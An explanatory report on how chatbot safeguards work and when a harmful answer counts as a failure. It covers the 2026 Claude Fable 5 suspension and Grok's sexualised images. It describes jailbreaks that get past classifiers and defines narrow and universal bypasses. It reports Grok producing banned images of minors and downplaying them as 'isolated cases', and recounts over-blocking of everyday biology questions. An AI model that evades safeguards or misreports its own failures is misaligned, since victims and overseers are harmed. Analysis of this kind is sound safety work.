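# When One Harmful Chatbot Answer Counts as a Safeguard Failure, and Who Should Be Told

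## How chatbot safeguards work and what "a single prompt" can mean

A chatbot safeguard is any measure a developer takes to stop an AI model from giving harmful help, such as instructions for a weapon or working code for a cyberattack. Developers train their models to refuse requests for such help, run filters on conversations, limit what some accounts can do, and search past traffic for signs of abuse. None of these measures works every time, and testers and would-be misusers keep finding requests that draw out answers the developer wanted to block. A way of wording requests that gets such an answer is called a bypass, or more commonly a jailbreak.

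People disagree about whether one harmful answer is a failure of the safeguards, a minor flaw, or an event that the authorities should hear about. The question became practical in June 2026, when a report of one bypass led to US export controls on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and to its suspension. Part of the disagreement is about values, but much of it comes from people using the same words for different events.

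### One request, several layers

When a user types a request that the developer prohibits, the first safeguard is the model's training, in which the developer has rewarded the model for declining or redirecting such requests.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, published with its model Astra, describes two safeguards. The first uses classifiers, or safety filters, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they score as harmful. For high-risk subjects, classifiers monitor the patterns of activity inside the model as it writes. If the patterns resemble the start of a harmful answer, the system pauses the output and runs a separate check. The second safeguard is a two-stage scan of every conversation. A fast model picks out messages that touch on biological, chemical or cyber risks, and a slower one compares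 the answer with a list of threats and blocks the most harmful answers.

OpenAI's safeguards also depend on the account. OpenAI is stricter about refusing requests from accounts it rates as risky, and it reserves some sensitive help for vetted researchers. When an account reaches a set risk threshold, OpenAI can give it a deeper automated review, sometimes followed by a human one, and may then restrict or ban it. So a user who gets one prohibited answer could lose the account before getting another.

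Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar arrangement. A probe that uses little compute monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second classifier. When that classifier blocks a request, most versions of the product send it to an older, weaker model, so the user often still gets a less capable answer.

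With this many layers, one filter can fail without the whole system failing. OpenAI's published bypass tests of Astra mostly attack the model with the production classifiers switched off, so a successful attack shows that one layer failed, and the full product might have caught it. A figure in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise covers only what the model writes, before any other layer acts. The company replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the new model writing the last reply, and estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy.

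A second layer of safeguards can make harmful answers much rarer. Anthropic sent the same kinds of clearly harmful request, in seven languages, to Fable 5.1 in two settings. Through the programming interface, with no standing instructions, 94.67% of the answers were harmless. On the consumer site, where the company adds its own written instructions to every conversation, 99.53% were. The share of bad answers fell by a factor of about eleven, and neither setting included the production classifiers. Classifiers can do even more against deliberate attacks. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's first version cut the success rate of bypass attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

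Adding a second safeguard layer helps more when it misses different requests from the first. Suppose refusal training and the classifier each miss one harmful request in twenty. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss one request in 400. If they miss exactly the same requests, the rate stays at one in twenty. Real systems fall somewhere in between, and OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that their errors overlap less. But the one-in-400 figure applies to a user who isn't trying to get past the safeguards, whereas an attacker looks for requests that both layers miss.

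OpenAI therefore says that, for biological weapons, it is "less concerned about a single model response bypassing one defensive layer". It argues that an attacker would need tailored help across many steps, and that refusals or bans would keep interrupting the work. This is reasonable for a weapon that takes months to build, but it doesn't apply to a reply that encourages a suicidal user, because a single message can cause the harm.

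### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Early words influence later ones, so a reply that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

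Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model responds differently to the same harmful prompt. He gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random seed. An AI judge labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got more than one label. Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label across runs. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and to noise in the judge.

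Responses to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts fell below his threshold for stability. Responses seem to vary most where the rule itself is vague. All four models are tiny compared with commercial chatbots and ran without outside filters, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current products. But the same mechanism exists in commercial chatbots, which also draw their words at random.

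A screenshot of one bad answer proves that the chatbot can give that answer, but it is very little evidence of how often it does. A developer who tries the prompt once and gets a refusal has shown about as little about how often the chatbot refuses. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its Astra tests by giving an automated attacker a limited number of attempts and passing the model only if it withstands all of them.

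### The safety margin

Stricter filters catch more harmful requests, but they also block more harmless ones (false positives), because a classifier can't separate the two perfectly. Looser filters reduce false positives but let more harmful requests through (false negatives), so the developer has to choose which mistakes to make.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones slip past. In a companion post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as authorised break-in tests, which professionals do every day but which would serve an attacker equally well. They should allow benign work such as debugging. Low-risk dual use, such as finding software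 weaknesses that other tools can already find, falls between the blocked and benign groups. Anthropic blocks a large fraction of these requests too, and they make up most of the safety margin.

Safeguards also block harmless requests. At launch, Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, but they affected some people heavily. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company released the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. A reworked classifier in August 2026 cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

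OpenAI's figures show the same trade-off. In tests by the outside evaluator SecureBio, the safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for the previous model. But it allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%.

Better engineering can ease the trade-off. Anthropic's first classifiers added 0.38% to the refusal rate on harmless queries. The next version refused 0.05% of them in a month of real traffic and was harder to bypass. For any given classifier, though, a stricter threshold still blocks more harmless queries along with the harmful ones.

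A bypass can defeat the filter and produce only an answer from inside the margin, which the developer blocked out of caution but considers harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. Such cases complicate any count of failures, because the filter failed but the answer may not be dangerous. An outsider might reasonably object that the developer sets the margin and so has a lot of influence over which bypasses count as minor.

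### Three meanings of "fails on a single prompt"

Imagine a public library with a chatbot that discusses detective novels. The only thing it must not do is reveal the murderer. The librarian could receive any of the following three reports, and someone might sum up each as "it failed on a single prompt".

In one case, the chatbot answered 100,000 questions last month and once gave out a name it should have withheld. Other people who type the same question get a refusal. It is natural to describe this as a rate of one bad answer in 100,000.

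In another case, a particular question about one novel gets the chatbot to name the murderer on the first try, no matter who asks. Anyone who hears about the question can use it to learn that novel's ending, but it doesn't give away the endings of other novels.

In the last case, somebody has found a wording that works with a question about any novel in the building. Even if it succeeds only one time in five, a patient reader can collect every ending in the catalogue, and so can anyone that reader tells. This is by far the worst of the three cases, even though it is less reliable on any single attempt than the trick with the one novel.

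The last two cases match a standard distinction between narrow and universal bypasses. A narrow bypass works for one request or a few closely related ones, while a universal bypass works across a wide range of prohibited requests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a universal bypass from ChatGPT's early days in which a single piece of text unlocked answers on cyberattacks, weapons and sexual content.

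OpenAI focuses on universal bypasses in cybersecurity because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needs its own bypass, the attack takes much more effort and the quality of the work drops. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with industry partners that scores breadth separately from ease of use. A bypass that works "on a single prompt or on the first or second try" scores high for ease but may score low for breadth if it reaches only one target.

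Headlines that say a chatbot failed on "a single prompt" usually don't specify whether the failure was a one-in-100,000 slip or a universal bypass, and the phrase can describe either.

### From a bad answer to a report

Different terms also describe how serious a problem is. The least serious is a prohibited output, such as the library chatbot naming the murderer. If a tester can make it happen again, the chatbot has a flaw, which is a reproducible weakness whether or not it has hurt anyone. A prompt that works once in twenty tries still counts as reproducible, because anyone willing to try a few dozen times can probably get it to work.

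If the name appears on the screen but the reader happens to look away, the event is a near miss, because it could have caused harm but did not. It is an incident if the reader sees the name and the book is ruined, since an AI system then contributed to harm. Some definitions of "incident" also include near misses, which can greatly change the number of incidents counted.

The highest level is the legally reportable event. A legal duty to report depends on what the law lists. In the library example, no statute covers spoiled novels, so the librarian has no duty to report leaked endings, however many there are. The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents" and California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", but many real flaws fall outside both.

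Events don't have to move up the ladder in order. A tester can establish a flaw in a laboratory before any user encounters it. Public trackers can list an event even if no safeguard has failed. The OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in its AI monitor, lists a model's launch under the heading "incident or hazard", citing the model's hacking abilities.

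Who should hear about a failure depends partly on what they can do about it. The developer can fix it, and Anthropic takes reports of possible Fable 5 cyber bypasses through HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers submit security flaws. A government can check whether other companies' models share the weakness and can restrict a product. Anthropic has promised to notify US officials of "significant" bypasses, which leaves the company to judge which ones are significant. CNAS proposes that government agencies receive reports themselves, reproduce the bypass, test it on other models and decide when to make it public. Members of the public can use the information to decide how far to trust a product, but a public report that includes the working text of a bypass also gives the bypass to anyone who wants to use it.

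There are four competing views on where on this ladder a failure begins and who should then be told. The strictest is that any prohibited output is a safeguard failure, however rare it is and whatever it contains. The second is that severity decides, so the first questions are what the bypass unlocks, for how many tasks, and how easily other people could use it. The third is that a bad answer is reportable only when it has hurt someone or, in some versions, come close. The fourth is that the failure rate decides, so a single answer means little until somebody has measured how often the safeguards fail across many attempts.

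## The Claude Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

In June 2026, one reported bypass led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 for 18 days. Anthropic and the US government gave very different accounts of how serious the bypass was. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the bypass look minor. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government released neither its order nor its reasons at the time. The government's account therefore comes mostly from officials' remarks and press reports.

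### From release to suspension

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners, who use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, with classifiers meant to keep users from reaching the model's hacking abilities. A bad enough bypass of these classifiers could therefore give those abilities to anyone with an account.

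Anthropic had said at launch that it probably couldn't make any model impossible to bypass. According to CNAS, it had also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, built a bypass of Fable within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic told US officials about the release date several times and that they did not object.

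Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a bypass within two days of the release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Amazon told Anthropic first. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him, not just Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

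On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times based on a copy of the letter, reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

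The order left US citizens free to use both models. But US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign residents and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

The Commerce Department had never used its export powers like this. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), explains that Lutnick relied partly on a rule meant to keep technology from foreign military intelligence services. In three earlier opinions, the department had told companies that using software over the cloud isn't an export. A customer sued over the order but dropped the case once access returned, so the suit didn't settle whether the order was lawful.

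On June 26 Lutnick let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, while Fable stayed blocked. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported the terms from a letter that Reuters had seen. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that he could bring the controls back if the company broke its commitments.

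### What the Amazon researchers got from the model

According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers got Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker could use. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the weakness. That code is the most worrying part of the finding, but Anthropic's first public account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the order, mentions only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities".

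Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. Its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities described in the report. Every model it tested, including Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

If the retest is right, the answers that Amazon collected gave an attacker nothing new, which is a strong argument against treating them as dangerous. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and published no success rates or numbers of attempts. The test also covered only what the Amazon researchers asked for. Even if those answers were harmless, Anthropic would still need to know what else the same method could have obtained.

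Anthropic responds that the bypass got only into the safety margin and gave access to "routine defensive cybersecurity work". That description is easy to accept for finding vulnerabilities, which people who defend software do every day, but it applies less obviously to the exploit code. The argument that the code is harmless depends mostly on the retest, since code that even a small, older model can write is unlikely to help an attacker much.

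At least one outside expert, Katie Moussouris, has read the report. She runs the security firm Luta Security and says that Anthropic, which gave her a copy, isn't paying her. She told Axios that the official reaction seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, the researchers had asked for help that defenders normally ask for and that AI models need to provide. She told The Atlantic, in an interview that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, that Fable had refused one request and then complied with another, which she called "the model working as intended".

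Moussouris has a good case that the help was ordinary, but the initial refusal suggests that something did go wrong. Anthropic had set its safeguards to block some of this work, and the researchers got it anyway. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* also paraphrases Moussouris as saying that the researchers bypassed Fable's guardrails.

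### The repair

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only this technique, not other ways of bypassing Fable's safeguards.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same exploit code in Anthropic's retest. If the retest is right, the new classifier did little to reduce what an attacker could obtain, but it sent programmers with harmless requests to a weaker model more often.

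The government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also examined the safeguards. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The news page of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists evaluations of several Chinese models, but none of its short summaries mentions Fable 5.

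If Anthropic reported CAISI's view accurately, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure prompted the order. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

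The two positions can still be consistent. CAISI may have reached its view only after June 12, and safeguards can be extraordinarily strong by the industry's standards without being strong enough for a model this capable. A published CAISI assessment with dates would help settle whether the positions conflict.

### A separate claim in the same week

Shortly after the release, and separately from Amazon's report, a well-known hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what the hacker said were the model's internal instructions.

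Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. It told SecurityWeek that Pliny had got the model to continue despite its own refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst risks. The company said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already public. It also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce dangerous content. Like the retest, these are Anthropic's findings about its own product.

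The two claims are easy to confuse. The security expert Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", which could describe either one.

Anthropic also defined jailbreaks differently in each case. It told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity. Amazon's finding wouldn't meet that definition either, since Anthropic says the finding gave no such help. But in its June 30 post, Anthropic defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and classed Amazon's finding as a minor one.

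### What the two sides disagreed on

The administration's fullest public account came from David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. He wrote on X that "a highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass. The administration then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and according to Sacks, "Dario refused." *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes Sacks's charge that the company "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". In its two posts, Anthropic complains about the lack of detail and describes the bypass as narrow, but does not address whether Amodei refused.

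Some basic facts are also in dispute. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential bypass, while CNAS writes that officials had heard of successful bypasses by Amazon and several other companies. Albergotti's source said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials never raised this in their talks about the bypass.

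Other motives would help explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5. Mythos was available only to selected partners and already had fewer safeguards, so a bypass of Fable is not much of a reason to withdraw it. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable was released. Amazon's report triggered the order but was probably not the only cause, so the case is weaker evidence of how the government would treat a single bypass of another company's model.

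The two sides also measured the danger differently. Anthropic compared what the bypass had produced with what other models could do. Officials seem to have cared more about the capabilities behind the safeguards. One official told Axios that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration first. Anthropic had encouraged this view by describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its "product as a munition in every press release", in a post quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

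Both sides used the word "jailbreak" and accepted that the Amazon researchers had got something out of Fable, but they had no agreed way to rate how serious it was. Anthropic's draft severity scale, which Amazon and other partners are helping to develop, is meant to provide one. An Anthropic source told Axios that the bypass revealed no flaw in the safety systems. That claim is hard to defend if a flaw is any reproducible weakness, because Anthropic later trained a classifier specifically to block the bypass.

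Anthropic and the government disagreed most sharply over how to respond to the bypass. Anthropic argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same rule to everyone. This follows if every model has narrow bypasses, as Anthropic and many security experts believe. But officials say they had let Anthropic choose between fixing the problem and withdrawing the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports the same complaint from a senior official.

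Anthropic says the government gave it 90 minutes. Developing the new classifier and discussing whether it was good enough took until June 30. No rule or agreement specified how long a developer should have to repair such a bypass, or whether the model could stay online in the meantime.

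## The view that any prohibited output is a failure

Anthropic and the US government argued over how dangerous the Fable 5 bypass was. On the strictest view, the safeguards failed however dangerous it was, because the developer had said its product would block certain requests and the product answered one of them. That counts as a failure even if the answer was harmless and only the tester saw it.

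The main attraction of this standard is that outsiders can apply it, because anyone who can read a company's usage policy can compare a single answer with it. Judging an answer's severity, by contrast, takes expertise and often access to other models for comparison. Finding out whether anyone came to harm can take months, and usually only the developer has the records to work out a failure rate. The standard also gives the developer less room to excuse itself. Anthropic used two different definitions of "jailbreak" in one month, and under this standard the choice between them wouldn't have mattered.

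Few people defend the strict version of this view. Among security companies, Malwarebytes comes closest in *Grok apologizes for creating image of young girls in sexualized attire* (2026), a blog post about xAI's chatbot. It argues that image models able to sexualise minors "should never go live without rigorous abuse testing". This demand is weaker than the strict view, because a developer could do that testing and the model could still occasionally produce such an image.

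Developers sometimes promise that their safeguards will block every prohibited request. In November 2026, Musk's companies said that Grok's protections "are designed to refuse any request" for explicit images of minors or real people, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026). Because "any" allows no errors, a single such image is a failure by the companies' own description.

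The view is also less extreme than it sounds, because people tend to hear "failure" as "emergency". Recording a flaw and declaring an incident are separate steps. To record a flaw, a tester writes down the request, the answer, the rule the answer broke and whether it happened again. Declaring an incident also requires evidence of harm, and may involve regulators or courts. Amazon's researchers could have recorded a flaw in Fable 5 on the day they found it, without anyone agreeing whether it threatened national security.

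A catalogue of incidents can't replace a record of flaws. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports, groups The Guardian's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI generates images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’* (2026) with 27 other reports under a single entry covering a wave of sexual images that Grok made. Counting entries would therefore show one event, whether Grok had made one image or millions.

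### When the output is itself the harm

The strict view is most convincing for sexual images of real people and of children, because the harm can be complete as soon as the image exists. A chatbot's answer about weapons or hacking matters mainly because of what somebody might do with it later. Dutch law bans creating deepfake nudes without consent, as well as distributing them (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*). Sexualised deepfakes of minors count as child sexual abuse material, which is illegal under US federal law.

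When a chatbot digitally undresses a woman in a photograph, the image harms her even if another app could have made it. So Anthropic's best defence in the Fable case, that weaker models could produce the same answers, doesn't work in such a case.

Blocking too much also does less harm in this area. A photograph doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to a sexual edit, and Canada's privacy commissioner accepts that checking consent may be impractical for a service like X or a freely available chatbot. A developer that wants to prevent all non-consensual images therefore has to refuse every sexual edit of a real person, including edits people request of themselves. This will annoy some users, but they lose much less than the people who asked Fable 5 ordinary questions about symptoms at launch and were refused.

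### How the Grok images spread

Grok is available through its own app and website, inside the social network X, and through an X account, @Grok, which replies publicly when users tag it. The fullest official account of what went wrong is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a finding under Canada's privacy law. xAI's usage policy already banned sexualising children and "depicting likeness of persons in a pornographic manner". On December 23 and 24, 2025, xAI added a button to X that let users edit any image on the site, including other people's.

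xAI and X Corp., the company that runs X, say they learned on December 28 that people were using Grok to make non-consensual sexual images. The same day, @Grok posted an apology for one image of two girls, whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing.

On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. @Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

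The companies told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards, but Conger and colleagues describe people simply asking the chatbot to remove clothing from photographs. Both accounts describe a failure by the strict standard, since the policy banned the images however the user asked for them. How users got the images still matters for the repair, because a filter that misses plain requests needs much more work than one that misses a clever trick.

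### What a chatbot's apology is worth

On January 1, @Grok told a user that there were "isolated cases" in which people had asked for and received images of minors in minimal clothing. It added that xAI was improving its safeguards "to block such requests entirely" (CBS News, *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors*). The next day the account wrote, "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Reuters, 2026). Many news outlets treated these posts as an admission.

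The account's replies are poor evidence of what the company knew. It generates them for whoever tags it, and a language model will produce a plausible explanation of its own faults whether or not it has seen any records. The Canadian commissioner describes the output of such models as "plausible-sounding – but not necessarily factually accurate". The account offered the word "isolated" as reassurance without giving a count, and it was the same account that was posting the images.

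When CBS asked xAI itself, the company replied "Legacy Media Lies". But KnowTechie reports that a member of xAI's technical staff posted publicly that the team was tightening the guardrails, which is a better sign that people at the company accepted the fault.

xAI still bears some responsibility for the chatbot's words. It operates the account and could have corrected the posts, or published a statement with a name and numbers attached. A useful disclosure would have stated which versions of Grok were affected, what period the company had searched and how many images it had found. For the standalone app, xAI could not have given that last number even months later. It told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable way to break down the harmful images by adults and minors.

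### How outsiders counted the images

Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted from January 1 to 7. One model identified images containing women, the other classified those images as sexual or not, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the 4.4 million posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

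The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that Musk had sued over earlier research, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made in a period beginning on December 29. The nonprofit's AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Grok made roughly 4.6 million images in that period, so this scales up to about 3 million sexualised images. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty.

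The two totals differ partly because the Center also counted men and children. It classed an image as sexual if the person was in a sexual position, wore revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or was covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would qualify, so the 3 million figure doesn't measure consent, although an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) calls all of these images non-consensual.

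Neither total strictly measures safeguard failures, because neither team compared the images with xAI's policy. A picture of a woman in a bikini isn't obviously "pornographic". In mid-January, X announced that it would stop @Grok from making images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", so the same picture might have been permitted on January 5 and a safeguard failure on January 20. The count for children is closer to a true failure count, because xAI had banned the sexualisation of children all along.

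The best evidence on whether "isolated" was true when @Grok posted it is a study by the nonprofit AI Forensics, cited in the Canadian findings. It covered more than 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. The findings don't give the overlap between the two groups, so we can't tell from them how many images of minors were sexualised by then. In the Center's slightly later sample, about one image in 200 was a sexualised image of a child. Engadget calculated in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* that, at Grok's volume, this meant one every 41 seconds.

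### Tests of the repair

On January 8, X limited @Grok's image tools to paying users, and xAI began blocking the account from answering requests for sexualised deepfakes. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it extended the same measures to every version of Grok on January 14. But Conger and colleagues reported on January 22 that the app and website still let users make sexual content in private. By then, the @Grok account ignored most requests to put women in bikinis but still dressed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

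The changes helped. AI Forensics found that by January 13 and 14 the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from over half to about 10%. X Corp. told the commissioner in March that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half, but this figure is harder to interpret because the company didn't say what the total had been. If it had been several million, more than a million violations would remain.

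In the Netherlands, a single output helped decide a court case. Offlimits, a centre that works on online sexual abuse, sued X and xAI, which argued that they had already taken measures. Shortly before the hearing, Offlimits used Grok to make a video of a nude person, according to Al Jazeera's *Dutch court bans xAI’s Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images*. The judge accepted that X had made some changes but found it unclear whether they were effective, The Record reported.

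One video can't give a failure rate, but it is enough to disprove a claim that the tool can no longer make such content. The strict view is most useful for testing such claims, which developers tend to make after a repair.

On March 26, the Amsterdam court banned Grok from making or distributing sexual images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent. It also barred X from offering Grok for as long as people can exploit it to generate illicit content, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Read literally, the order treats any prohibited output as a failure. Probably no image generator could prove that people cannot exploit it in this way.

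Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, as Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported. Wired's finding shows that xAI had failed to remove images, but not that Grok was still making them.

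### What the regulators decided

Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that both companies had broken privacy law, and criticized them for taking more than ten days to introduce technical measures. He recommended suspending Grok's image tool until they could show the safeguards were sufficient. The companies agreed to annual outside audits and regular monitoring but refused the suspension. "I can't force them to do it," the commissioner said, as quoted in INsauga's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*.

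*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), from the British regulator Ofcom, sets out a more forgiving test than the strict view. Under the Online Safety Act, a platform must take "proportionate measures" to keep users from encountering illegal content, and must remove such content swiftly once it knows about it. One illegal image doesn't by itself prove a breach. Ofcom opened the case on January 12 and had not decided it by its latest update in October. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

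The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 to assess whether X had properly judged and reduced the risks of adding Grok. It had not reached a decision by December 3, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, criticised X's three earlier risk reports. None assessed Grok, and one listed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". xAI's privacy assessment similarly rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a low risk, and both companies assumed the risk was small before anyone had counted the cases.

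French police searched X's Paris office in February as part of a wider investigation of the platform. Prosecutors passed the case to investigating judges in May, after Musk failed to appear for questioning, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November, alleging that they misled consumers about Grok's safety. Barmann (2026) reports in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* that Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law and will have to prove the number of violations at trial. The penalty could therefore be large if the count is high.

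### A rule that every model breaks

Outside this area, the strict view is impractical. Anthropic doubts that it can make any model's safeguards impossible to bypass, and models also produce prohibited outputs in ordinary use. OpenAI estimated 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6. At that rate, a service that wrote ten million replies a day would record 860 failures daily if no other safeguard caught them. If every company recorded that many, the count wouldn't help a regulator find the company that needs attention.

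Many of those alarms would also involve no real danger, because the strict standard counts any answer from within the safety margin as a failure. A company that widened its margin to be careful could record more failures without any increase in danger.

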